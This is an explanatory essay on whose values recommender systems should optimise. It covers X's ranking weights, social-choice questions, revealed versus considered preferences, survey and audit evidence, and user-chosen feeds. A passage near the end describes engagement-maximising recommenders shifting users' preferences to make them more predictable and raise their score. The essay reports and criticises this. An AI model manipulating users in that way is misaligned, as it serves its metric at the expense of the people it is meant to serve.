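# Whose values should a recommender optimise for? Combining people's differing judgments about good information

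## What does a recommender optimise for, and where do values come in?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for people, usually without their having searched for it. Social media feeds, news aggregators, music and video services and online shops all use recommenders. Nobody can search for a news event they have not yet heard of, so a recommender has to work without a query. It therefore needs a target, meaning a quantity to maximise, and somebody has to choose it. Most large platforms build theirs mainly from engagement, such as clicks, replies, shares and watch time. People disagree about what they want to see and about what is worth seeing, so any target will favour some of them over others.

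### From candidates to a ranked feed

The social network X, formerly Twitter, was the first very large platform to publish substantial parts of its ranking code. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) describes four stages in the 2025 version. When a user opens the "For You" timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts found by modelling the user's interests. Machine-learning models then estimate how likely the user is to like each post, reply to it and so on, and the system scores the posts on those estimates. Filters before and after the scoring remove posts that are too old, already seen or flagged for safety. Finally, the system mixes in advertisements. Most commercial recommenders work similarly, as *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) explains. Many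 add a step that compares the top items with one another, so that a user does not get ten posts in a row on the same subject.

The score is a sum. For each post the system holds a list of probabilities, one for each thing the user might do. It multiplies every probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

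The post with the highest score goes to the top. Twitter released the formula for this score in 2023, the first time a major social media platform had done so, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists the fifteen actions that the January 2026 version predicts, from likes, replies and reposts to blocking the author and reporting the post.

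Suppose a recommender ranks two posts using only likes and replies. Post A has a 10% chance of a like from this user and a 1% chance of a reply. Post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply. If a like and a reply count the same, A scores 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 and B scores 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07, so A comes first. If a reply is worth ten likes, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34, so B comes first. B overtakes A once a reply is worth more than three likes.

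| A reply is worth | Score of A | Score of B | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 like | 0.11 | 0.07 | A |
| 3 likes | 0.13 | 0.13 | tie |
| 10 likes | 0.20 | 0.34 | B |
| 27 likes | 0.37 | 0.85 | B |

The bottom two rows use X's own rates. In 2023 the company weighted a reply at 13.5 and a like at 0.5, which makes a reply worth 27 likes. Li and Gao (2026) note in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* that the weights X published in August 2026 cut a reply's weight to 5, which makes it worth ten likes.

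Some weights are negative. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade-press article on the August release, gives −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report to the moderators, compared with +20 for copying the link. The weights multiply the probability that this particular viewer will act, not a count of what others have done. Readers of the code quickly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, but X's engineers corrected them in a note the next day, adding that a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like. Even so, a small chance of a report can change the ranking. At X's current weights, post A scores 0.10 and post B 0.17, but a chance of three in ten thousand that the viewer will report B is enough to put A back above B.

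### Forecasts and judgments

Li and Gao separate two jobs that this formula combines: predicting whether a user will reply, and deciding how much a reply is worth. The platform can check its prediction against what the user then does. The worth of a reply is a judgment that data on past clicks can't settle. A company can tune the weights by experiment, keeping whichever set brings people back most often, but choosing that goal is still a judgment that return visits are what counts.

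Adding the terms together is also a choice. In a weighted sum, a like always counts as a fixed fraction of a reply, however few replies the post is likely to get. Li and Gao tried rules without this property. In one of them, likes and reposts only multiply the score from replies and quotes, so a post with no predicted replies or quotes scores zero however popular it may be. They rebuilt X's 2023 ranking model, fitted a simulation to a collection of 40 million posts about the 2024 US election, and changed only the scoring rule. New weights did little to reduce exposure to posts linking to low-credibility outlets, and could even increase it. The rules that required replies or quotes first did reduce it, without lowering total engagement. However, this is a simulation, and it assumes that a reply is a more thoughtful act than a like, which may not be true for political posts.

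Values also enter through what the formula leaves out. None of the fifteen actions is "learned something true" or "understood the other side". Such effects help a post only to the extent that they make people click, reply or linger, unless the platform adds a separate signal for them. Some platforms do, and Stray and colleagues mention scores for the credibility of a source, the diversity of a playlist and whether an item tends to inspire people.

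### Preference, value, quality

Preferences, values and judgments of quality are easily confused. A preference is one person's ranking of options. For example, a woman may prefer watching football to reading about the city budget. A value is more general. Stray and colleagues use a definition from the design literature, "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The same woman may believe that citizens ought to know how the city spends their money. A judgment of quality is about the item itself. She may think the budget article is excellent, and recommend it to a neighbour, on an evening when she doesn't want to read it herself.

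Engagement is imperfect evidence of the first of these, since what people click on often differs from what they say they want. It is only indirect evidence of her values and her judgments of quality. A platform that wants to rank by quality has to ask users, paid raters or editors to judge it. The Swedish public broadcaster, for instance, has its editors rate every story for importance, public service value and lifespan.

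The quality of information can mean at least its accuracy (are the claims true?), importance (does the subject matter, and to how many people?), clarity (can the intended reader follow it?) or usefulness (does it help this reader to decide or do something?). Information often has one of these qualities without another. A report of a celebrity's lunch can be accurate but unimportant, and a video promoting a false cure can be clear but worse than useless. Stray and colleagues separate accuracy from informativeness, which they define as getting the right information to the right people at the right time. Informativeness therefore depends on the reader as well as the text. A diet video, for example, may be harmless to most viewers but harmful to someone with an eating disorder. Two people who rate the same article differently may therefore be answering different questions, and a single quality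 score won't show that difference.

### The range of values, and their conflicts

The Stray paper has twenty-one authors, including academics and staff of Meta, Google, Spotify and the BBC. They assembled a list of values from four earlier compilations, including a survey of AI ethics documents and a large BBC study of its users, and added some from care ethics and African philosophical traditions. About forty members of the Partnership on AI, a body of companies, universities and civil-society groups, then rated and discussed the list. It covers usefulness, well-being, legal and human rights, public discourse and safety, with many entries under each. The paper does not present the list as universal, and forty specialists are a narrow group to consult on what humanity finds important.

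The list is more useful for showing which values conflict. Free expression conflicts with safety, because a platform where people can say anything will make some users feel threatened. Privacy conflicts with usefulness. A system that infers from someone's behaviour that he may be ill could give him an early warning, but the inference also intrudes on his privacy. Entertaining content may satisfy a user tonight when informative content would have served him better over a year. What suits each individual can also leave society worse off. Other tradeoffs are between people, when a change helps some users and harms others, or between groups with different roles, such as those who make content and those who consume it.

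Such conflicts enter the ranking formula through routine product development. Suppose a company wants its news feed to show people more political perspectives. Someone must first define diversity in a way raters can apply, for example by asking whether a set of articles includes constructive contributions from several sides. Engineers then train a model on the raters' answers, add its output to the ranking and test the result on a small share of users. If diversity rises and engagement falls, Stray and colleagues report, teams inside the company negotiate over whether the gain justifies the loss. Their account relies on the practitioners among them because companies publish little about the process. The negotiation in effect sets the weight of political tolerance relative to clicks, much as the formula weights replies relative to likes.

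### Why a personal feed is still a collective one

The problem remains even when each user receives a personalised ranking, because the model can predict how a person will react to a post she has never seen only by drawing on other people's reactions. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to train the model on the logged behaviour of many users, find those whose tastes resemble this user's, and look at what else they enjoyed. Someone who liked two gardening videos gets a third because strangers who liked the first two also liked that one. On X, a complaint about a post likewise mainly affects what is recommended to people who behave like the complainer. Users who react to everything give the model much more to learn from than those who read without reacting.

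The weights are collective in a plainer sense, because X's published formula uses the same weights for every user, even though the probabilities differ. Two people can see entirely different posts and still have both feeds ordered on the assumption that a reply is worth ten likes. That assumption applies even to a user who regards most replies as quarrelling. The weights are collective in this sense whether or not one person's feed affects other people.

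### Standing, measurement, aggregation

If every feed combines the preferences of many people, the way it combines them needs a defence. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) sets out what has to be decided when AI of any kind does this. Baum argues that society has no single aggregate view, so designers can't avoid choosing a machine's ethics by having it learn them from society, as many hope to do. There are many possible aggregate views, and which one the machine arrives at depends on three decisions.

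The first is standing, or whose views are counted. Baum's example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Speed suits them, but the pollution affects people outside the car, who have no say. In recommenders, small technical rules can determine who has standing. When X ranks posts, it counts a complaint against a post only if the person complaining saw the post in their home feed. This is meant to prevent a crowd from affecting a post's ranking by following a link from a group chat to report it. The rule is a sensible guard against such organised attacks, but it also denies standing to people who sincerely object to a post that someone sent them.

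The next question is how to measure those people's views. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from watching her will speed, while one that asks her how she ought to drive will save energy, and either result could be taken as her true view. The difference between methods can be large. He cites a review of 41 studies of how heavily people discount the future, in which the measured annual rates ran from −6% to infinity. Part of that spread reflects what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from how the rates were measured.

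Values also come in through aggregation, the rule that turns many views into one. Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from whoever talked to it, and a few persistent users taught it obscenities that most people did not want. Baum calls this a "vote early and often" principle and suggests that one vote per person might have worked better. He also points to values that people refuse to trade off against anything else. If one person holds that nobody may ever pollute to excess and another that nobody may ever restrict how people drive, a procedure that adds up how strongly people feel has to cap the strength of both views, and so misstates what each person believes. A weighted sum has the same problem when a user believes that no number of likes could make up for a slur.

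Designers cannot leave these decisions to the system, because the system needs them before it can start. Even a vote on who may vote requires a first set of voters. Women in the United States, for example, gained the vote when men voted to grant it. Designers also cannot avoid these decisions by saying that crowds judge better than individuals. That claim depends on a standard of "better", and taking the standard from the crowd would be circular.

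Baum concludes that the case for deriving a machine's ethics from society is weak, and that the three decisions can matter more than whether to do so at all. His first conclusion seems too strong. Someone must draw up the initial rules, but that doesn't make all rules equally an imposition, and Baum himself grants that consulting people reduces how much designers impose. A constitution's authors weren't elected under it either, yet people still distinguish constitutions that allow amendment from those that don't. His point that the decisions are unavoidable does hold for recommenders, including those whose makers say they simply give people what they want. The engineers who gave a reply a weight of 13.5, and later 5, were deciding how to aggregate. X now makes part of that work public, so users can look up the weight of a reply, but the company still sets it. X let outside researchers review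 the August 2026 code before release, as Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, but it held back the systems that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules.

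## Do clicks or considered answers show what a person wants?

A company that ranks by engagement can say it only gives people what they choose. Economists use the term *revealed preference* for what a person's choices suggest they want, an idea that goes back to Paul Samuelson's work in 1938. A *stated preference* is what they say they want when asked. A *considered preference* is what they would want after getting the relevant information and thinking it over. All three can differ. A man may watch a gossip clip to the end, say in a survey that he wants fewer like it, and conclude, after thinking about how he spends his evenings, that a little gossip does him no harm.

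### The case for watching what people do

Behaviour has advantages as evidence. Users provide it without extra effort, and platforms collect far more of it than they could get from surveys. Choices also involve trade-offs. Someone who watches a video for ten minutes gives up other uses of that time, but someone can tell a survey they would like more documentaries without giving up anything. People may also misreport their preferences, and the wording of a question can change the answer, as *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out.

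One action can have many explanations. In the 1970s the economist Amartya Sen argued that we cannot infer a person's preferences from their behaviour alone. Someone who sees a smoker light up can't tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or ashamed of having bought another pack. *Recommended Selves* (Brown, 2026) applies the argument to a user who skips one video and stops at the next for twelve seconds. He may like such videos, he may have found this one eye-catching but think it a waste of time, or he may have hated it. He may not have been watching at all, because his wife had started talking to him. A recommender that records only the twelve seconds will treat all these cases alike and show him more videos like it.

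There is also evidence that people act against their own wishes. Brown cites an experiment by the economists Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, who offered people limits on their phone use that they could not easily override. Someone whose behaviour always matched their preferences would have no use for such a limit, yet 78% set binding ones without being paid to and kept them to the final weeks. Over twelve weeks screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%.

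### Two selves and one feed

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this conflict mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They give the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. A kind host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping someone will take it away. Like this host, the platform in the model aims only to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading them rather than from greed.

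Each user consists of an impulsive self, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a reflective self, which looks ahead. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as that self is still interested.
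- *W* is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call it the span of the content.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self. They call it moreishness.

A session has two parts. The reflective self is interested for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that the user would like to stop, but goes on for as long as the items keep hooking the impulsive self, which is *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These items are worth nothing to the reflective self and each costs it *W*. Adding the two parts gives:

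session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

welfare = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and stays away if it expects welfare to be negative.

Suppose an item is worth 3, the alternative is worth 1, and *q* is 0.8. The user then wants five items and gains 2 from each, or 10 in all. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

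| Moreishness (*p*) | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Session length | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.95 | none | none | 0 (user stays away) | 0 |

A platform that tracks session length sees steady improvement until the user suddenly quits. Sessions are longest, at fifteen items, when *p* is 10/11, and welfare is then zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that welfare is always zero when sessions are longest if only moreishness varies. The platform can't detect the problem from session length, because ten-item sessions could come from content with a *q* of 0.9 and no moreishness, which gives the user a welfare of 20, or from the original content with a *p* of 5/6, which gives 5.

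Engaging content isn't necessarily bad for people. If more moreish items are also more valuable, some moreishness helps. For example, if an item's value rises from 3 towards 4 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, welfare climbs from 10 to about 11.5 at a *p* of 0.55 and then falls. Engagement can also mislead without any impulsive self, when content takes longer to deliver what the user came for. A series of ten instructional videos may hold someone longer than the one short video that would have solved the problem. But if nothing on the platform is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

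A platform therefore needs other evidence to learn which situation it is in, and a small survey may be enough. The platform can ask users how satisfied they were after sessions of different lengths. If satisfaction rises with length at first and then falls, the content is probably valuable but too moreish. The platform can also ask users how much of their time on the app they regret. But zero regret would be a poor target, because people who never open the app would also meet it.

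Kleinberg and colleagues assume in their model that the reflective self is right, and they count its preferences as the person's actual ones. This is plausible for someone who wishes she could stop scrolling at midnight, but less so for someone who feels guilty about any evening without self-improvement. Her impulsive self may be the better judge of when she needs a rest.

### What it costs to train a feed

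Users can influence what such a system shows them. Many know that watching a video brings more like it, and some scroll past things they would enjoy to keep similar items out of their feed. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, analyses when this is worth the effort. In the model, a user's reflective self decides whether to start an item, and their impulsive self decides how long to stay. The algorithm maximises time spent and uses each refusal to infer the user's type.

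A user may want calm music for work but also love a singer whose songs distract her. If she plays the singer whenever the app offers him, she listens longer, so the app keeps offering him. To change the recommendations, she has to refuse him so often that he brings in less total listening time than the calm music does. Each time she refuses, she gives up a song she would have partly enjoyed. If many other listeners want the singer, the app favours him more strongly by default, which makes it harder for her to show that she is different.

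When that default is strong, holding back pays only for a user who looks far enough ahead. If the better content is worth *r*(*b*) to her and the tempting content *r*(*a*), she must plan over more than

*r*(*b*) / (*r*(*b*) − *r*(*a*))

interactions. With values of 10 and 8 that means more than five, and with values of 10 and 9 it means more than ten. Steering is thus hardest when the tempting content is nearly as good, although in that case she also loses less by giving in. A user who doesn't look that far ahead will take the tempting item every time, and the algorithm will in effect have trained her.

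A button that takes a little effort to press can help, because it lets the user express a dislike without refusing the item altogether. Suppose the values are 10 and 8, the tempting content keeps her engaged twice as long as the better content, and the effort of pressing the button counts as a loss of 1. The required horizon then falls from 5 to 3.5. Shirali assumes that users know what everything is worth to them and that the algorithm has perfect information about their strategies. Real users have to guess whether a button does anything, so the true burden is probably heavier than the formula implies.

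### What Twitter users said about their own feeds

These models show that engagement and welfare can diverge. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined whether they do so on a real platform, through an audit of Twitter. In February 2023 the researchers recruited 806 American users who followed at least fifty accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and covered the screen while it did so. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet they reported its author's emotions and their own, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. For political tweets they also judged how partisan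 the tweet was, whether it expressed hostility to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

The chronological feed is a useful comparison because it already reflects whom people choose to follow. If the engagement feed is angrier, those choices can't fully explain the difference.

Milli and colleagues found that the engagement feed's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores vary. For political tweets, the difference was 0.75 SD. Partisanship and hostility to the reader's political out-group were each 0.24 SD higher. Readers felt worse about the other side after seeing the engagement feed's political tweets, by 0.17 SD, and slightly better about their own, by 0.08 SD. They also felt more anger, sadness and anxiety, but more happiness too. The results were broadly similar when the researchers had GPT-4 label the same tweets.

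When asked what they wanted, users rated the engagement feed's tweets 0.06 SD higher overall than the chronological feed's, but its political tweets 0.18 SD lower. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with the engagement feed. Revealed preference therefore favours that feed, while stated preference favours it only slightly overall and favours the chronological feed on politics. These differences are modest and don't support the claim that people dislike what the algorithm shows them, but they do undermine the claim that it merely gives people the political content they want.

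Milli and colleagues also built a feed from users' stated preferences. They scored each user's roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the user wanted to see more like them, and kept the top ten. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. But almost all of the improvement in partisanship and hostility came from showing people fewer tweets by the other side and less hostility towards their own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same, so people apparently object more to attacks on their own group than to attacks in general.

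This doesn't fit well with the two-selves picture, in which bias belongs to the impulsive self. Agan and colleagues did find evidence for that picture on Facebook, where engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group and ranking by stated preference reduced this. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be different, because people hold it deliberately. If so, more reflection won't necessarily remove it, and a recommender's designers would still have to decide whether a considered wish to see opponents insulted should count. Milli and colleagues also tried a small change to the rule, breaking ties in favour of tweets without out-group hostility. This greatly reduced such hostility without giving people more content from their own side.

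### What the audit leaves open

The re-ranking could choose only from about twenty tweets, half of which the engagement algorithm had already picked. A larger pool might have included civil posts from the other side that users would have welcomed. The audit captured each feed at a single moment, so it can't show lasting effects on attitudes or how people would change what they post if the ranking changed. The algorithm also influenced the comparison feed, because people often follow accounts that it first showed them. Participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

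Another limit is that the survey question, "Do you want to see tweets like this?", measures stated preferences that people give in a few seconds, with up to twenty tweets to rate. These answers are more deliberate than clicks but less considered than what people would say after an hour's thought.

Later work complicates the result about political sides. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) gave young Americans one minute with a mock feed of eight posts and recorded what they engaged with. They then asked participants to divide ten coins among similar posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. Participants gave most of their coins, but not most of their clicks, to reliable sources. In interviews, twenty participants built a news feed for a fictional person, such as a young activist or a young conservative.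 These feeds favoured trustworthy sources and were about as politically mixed as a feed ranked by engagement.

Milli's participants were choosing for themselves and Kim's were choosing for someone else, so this result may favour stated preferences less than it seems to. People may well think a citizen ought to hear both sides and still prefer not to themselves. The researchers had also balanced the fifteen available posts. And they screened out volunteers who showed no gap between coins and clicks, so we can't tell from the study how common the gap is.

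Experiments that switched Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed found no change in how much they disliked the other party, so the bad feeling that Milli and colleagues measured after single tweets may fade. Other changes to a feed do seem to have an effect. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with 9,386 people over six months. Together, the rankings narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, though users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. None of the five ranked posts by what each user said they wanted, so Milli's alternative has not yet been tested this way.

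### What would a person want on reflection?

If clicks are too impulsive and survey answers too hasty, perhaps a recommender should optimise for considered preferences. Philosophers have tried to define these. Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to watch another clip, from second-order desires about what to want. His unwilling addict wants the drug but doesn't want to want it. Brown argues that recommenders built on behaviour put many users in a mild version of this position, because behaviour reveals so little about second-order desires.

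A second-order desire can still rest on ignorance. Philosophers who hold informed-desire theories try to correct for this by considering what a person would want if they knew more. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant facts to mind. A man who watches crime videos because he thinks his city is getting more dangerous might lose interest once he takes in the fact that crime has fallen.

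In Peter Railton's 1986 account, what is good for me is what a fully informed version of me would want *me* to want in my actual situation. In his example, a dehydrated traveller craves milk, but his informed self would want him to want clear fluids. This difference from Brandt matters for information because someone who already knew everything would have no wish to read the news, but might want her ignorant self to read it. For James Griffin, in *Well-Being* (1986), an informed desire is one that a person forms by understanding what the thing is really like, which takes more than knowing more facts about it.

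David Sobel and Connie Rosati raised the best-known objections to such accounts in the mid-1990s. Sobel argued that an adviser comparing the lives open to me must know what each is like from the inside, and that no single person can know this. Part of what it is like to grow up Amish is not knowing other ways of life, so an adviser who has already tried other lives can't experience that life as an Amish person would. If she forgets each life before starting the next, it's unclear how she could later weigh them all fairly. She might even see my limited life as I would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that it isn't worth living.

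Rosati worried that someone who had taken in all that information would probably have a different character from mine, so I might have no reason to treat what she wants for me as authoritative. We could require her to keep the traits that make her recognisably me, but those traits also limit what she can appreciate, so she would no longer be fully informed.

These objections are strong against the idea that full information would reveal one correct answer, but weaker against modest improvements in what a person knows. A user who sees how many hours she spent on a feed last month, and then says what she'd like to change, doesn't need to have lived every possible life. Her answer is better informed than her clicks. But if full information doesn't lead to one answer, her conclusion may depend on which facts she sees and in what order, and someone has to choose those.

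### Trying to measure it

Several researchers have tried to build recommenders around such preferences. Mohamed Lechiakh and Alexandre Maurer called the aim "volition learning" and summed it up in the question of what you would prefer to prefer. An obvious way to find out is to ask people, but their answers are still stated preferences, even though they are about the people's own preferences.

"System-2 recommenders", which Agarwal and colleagues proposed in 2024, infer what people value from when they return, without asking them. The method assumes that instant gratification brings a person back soon or not at all, while something of real value keeps bringing them back for longer. A system that models the timing of visits could in principle separate the two and rank items by their lasting value. However, Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, and it relies on gratification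 fading quickly. A person who opens an app every morning out of a habit she dislikes would look like a satisfied user. Milli and colleagues' audit describes an earlier method, by Milli and others, that combines surveys with behaviour. It counts passive signals such as watch time only to the extent that they agree with what users say they want and help to predict it.

*Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) tests a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that prompts people to reflect while they scroll. If a user watches several video-game clips and then dislikes one, the extension may suggest a preference to avoid video games. It then removes and adds videos, and imitates the user's behaviour to steer YouTube's own algorithm. In a ten-day trial with fifteen people, those with the full system revised their preferences 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for those who had to take the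 initiative themselves. Videos that users said they wanted made up 49% of the feed with Compass and 20% without it. The trial was too small to say much about users in general, but it suggests that people rarely stop to reflect unless prompted.

Asking people about a preference can also create it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), people worked with a system to figure out what they wanted from a feed. They often adopted, edited or reacted against the options it proposed, rather than simply reporting wishes they already had. This may be a normal part of thinking, since a friend's question can also help us discover what we want. But it gives whoever writes the prompts some influence over the answers, just as a feed's designer has influence over the clicks.

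### Preferences that the feed has formed

A feed may change what people want as well as respond to it. Philosophers call a related problem *adaptive preferences*, preferences that people adjust to fit what they can get. Jon Elster's example is the fox in the fable, who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. Giving the fox no grapes then satisfies his preference, but only because he couldn't reach them. Similarly, a reader whose feed has never contained good local reporting may not miss it.

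A recommender can change what people want as well as limit their options. Suppose a woman joins a platform to watch documentaries, but angry political clips keep people watching longer. After a year of seeing both, she watches mostly the clips. The platform now predicts her behaviour better and her engagement has risen, but it no longer serves the preference she came with. *Solutions to preference manipulation* notes that when a system keeps learning from its users, it is hard to tell whether it has learned what they like, they have changed on their own, or it has taught them to behave in ways that raise its score. A system that maximises engagement has an incentive to do the last of these, even if nobody at the company intends it, and it can predict people better if it makes them more predictable.

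Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, notes that one can satisfy a preference by changing the world to fit it or by changing the preference to fit the world. A target that rewards only satisfaction does not distinguish between the two.

A recommender can't avoid influencing people, and some of that influence is welcome. Brown discusses a BBC journalist, Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting lesbian storylines and a "sapphic" playlist. The suggestions raised a question that she then answered for herself. But users can misread suggestions. A feed may show a woman conservative religious content because of where she lives, and she may conclude that it has detected something about her character. Brown therefore wants recommenders to explain their suggestions.

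*Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) summarises a proposal by Carroll and colleagues to estimate how recommendations will shift people's preferences and avoid the undesirable shifts. This requires a standard for which shifts are undesirable. Judging by the preferences people start with would rule out every acquired taste, while judging by those they end up with would allow any manipulation that succeeds. The remaining option is to judge by what people want their preferences to become. For example, someone may hope to learn to enjoy opera and not to become angrier about politics. This is probably the best standard available, but it isn't independent of the feed, since a year of recommendations can change people's hopes of this kind as well as their tastes.

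### Are preferences the wrong target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, 2024) concludes that the search for the right preferences is itself a mistake. The paper criticises the common assumption that an AI system does right by a person if it satisfies that person's preferences, and right by a society if it satisfies everyone's preferences added together.

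One of their reasons is that a preference leaves out much of what people value. Two readers may both rank an investigative article above a gossip column, one because it is fair and the other because it embarrasses a politician she hates. From these rankings alone, a system can't tell how either reader would judge an article that is fair to that politician. Another reason, close to Baum's point about values that people refuse to trade off, is that giving each option a single score assumes a common scale that may not exist.

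"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems follow standards suited to their role rather than people's preferences, and that the people affected negotiate those standards. Similarly, a librarian has duties such as taking requests seriously, being honest about sources and keeping people's reading private. Readers with very different values can accept those duties, and nobody expects the librarian to hand over whatever a reader stares at longest or to work out what the reader's ideal self would borrow.

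Defenders of preferences can rightly reply that people's views about the librarian's duties are preferences too. But the proposal would still change what the system does, because it would follow rules that people had reasons to accept instead of trying to maximise a score that stands for what they want. A recommender's role is harder to define. An editor selects what matters, a librarian answers requests and an entertainer tries to hold the audience's attention, while a social media feed does some of each. Preferences still matter in all of these roles, because a librarian who ignored what readers asked for would be a bad one.

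## Could each user simply choose their own ranking?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want the people a recommender affects to negotiate its standards. Millions of people who disagree could negotiate forever, so a simpler answer is to let each user decide. One user could rank posts by recency, another by kindness, and a third could let a newspaper or an AI model do the ranking. Users then wouldn't have to agree on what makes a post worth seeing.

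### The case for choice

A feed can take up hours of a person's day, and choosing how to spend one's attention is about as personal as choosing which books to read. If a user who dislikes quarrels could lower the weight that X gives to replies, she would get a feed that suits her, and a neighbour who enjoys arguments would lose nothing.

Individual choice also removes the central arbiter. When a few companies rank posts for billions of people, one owner's whim affects all of them, and a government that wants to bury a story has only a few companies to pressure. Scholars have therefore argued for *middleware*, meaning outside services that users can choose to rank or filter a platform's posts. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reviews that argument. If there are many such services, a bad one mainly affects the people who picked it, and they can leave.

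Most importantly, letting users choose their own rankings allows people to live with a disagreement they can't settle. Europe's Catholics and Protestants never resolved their quarrel over doctrine, but it mattered much less once each side could worship in its own way. Baum's three decisions also look easier, because each user has full standing over their own feed and none over anyone else's, the system can ask users what they want, and there seems to be nothing left to aggregate.

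### Feeds that other people build

Bluesky, a social network similar to X, has over 45 million users and has let them choose their own ranking since 2023. Anyone can publish a ranking algorithm, called a custom feed, and users can add several to the app and swipe between them. *Paper Skygest* (2026) explains that when a user opens a custom feed, Bluesky sends the user's identifier to a server outside the company, which returns a ranked list of posts.

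Zhou and colleagues interviewed 24 creators of such feeds and two developers of the tools for building them. Most of these feeds collect posts that contain certain words or hashtags, but some creators go further. One news feed includes posts only from a vetted list of organisations, an art feed favours posts by people with few followers, and another feed recommends posts based on whom each reader follows.

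Subscribers to a custom feed can choose their editor but still depend on that editor's judgment. The creator of one professional feed considers posts about Israel bombing hospitals medically relevant and allows them, knowing that some readers may take offence. Readers who disagree can switch to another feed if a suitable one exists. Building a feed is harder, since many creators struggle with even the basic filters, and only three of the 24 ran their own systems. The work is also mostly unpaid. One developer, whose tool hosts thousands of feeds, said donations from about 150 supporters no longer covered server costs.

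### Sliders and agents

Another approach is to let users adjust a single algorithm. MySky, a Bluesky feed that Jonathan Stray and Renée DiResta introduced in September 2026, has a slider for each part of its ranking. Users set how much of the feed comes from people they follow, posts those people liked, familiar authors and topics, and popular posts. They also set the weights for engagement and for a constructiveness score, which rewards qualities such as reasoned argument, curiosity and respect. The two weights are equal by default. A panel also shows why each post appeared, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*.

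Large platforms offer less control. Instagram launched "Your Algorithm" for its short videos in December 2025, as Leib and Dunn (2025) reported in *Instagram gives users control of their algorithms in new feature*. Users can edit a list of topics the system has inferred they like. According to Social Media Today, Instagram has since extended the feature to its main feed. The company still decides how much weight the list gets relative to everything else.

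People can also describe the feed they want in words. In March 2026, the team behind Bluesky announced Attie, an assistant that uses Anthropic's Claude models to build a feed from a written request (The Indian Express, *Bluesky introduces Attie, a new app that lets users vibe-code their own social feed*, 2026).

Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *The Moral Case for Using Language Model Agents for Recommendation*, argue for going further and giving each person their own agent. They object that today's recommenders depend on watching people constantly, give power to whichever company watches the most people, treat behaviour as if it were considered preference, and leave users little say over their own attention.

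The proposed agent would keep a plain-language description of its user's preferences, which the user could read and correct. It would search the web as well as social media, keep track of what it had already shown, and match new material to the description. A researcher could get one digest of new papers from journals, mailing lists and forums without visiting X. The agent could also learn what its user values by talking with them, an idea Lazar (2024) develops in *Frontier AI Ethics* under the name "Attention Guardians".

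This would weaken one reason a personal feed is still collective. A language model can judge whether a post suits its user by reading it, without needing strangers' clicks, although it learned to read from what millions of other people wrote.

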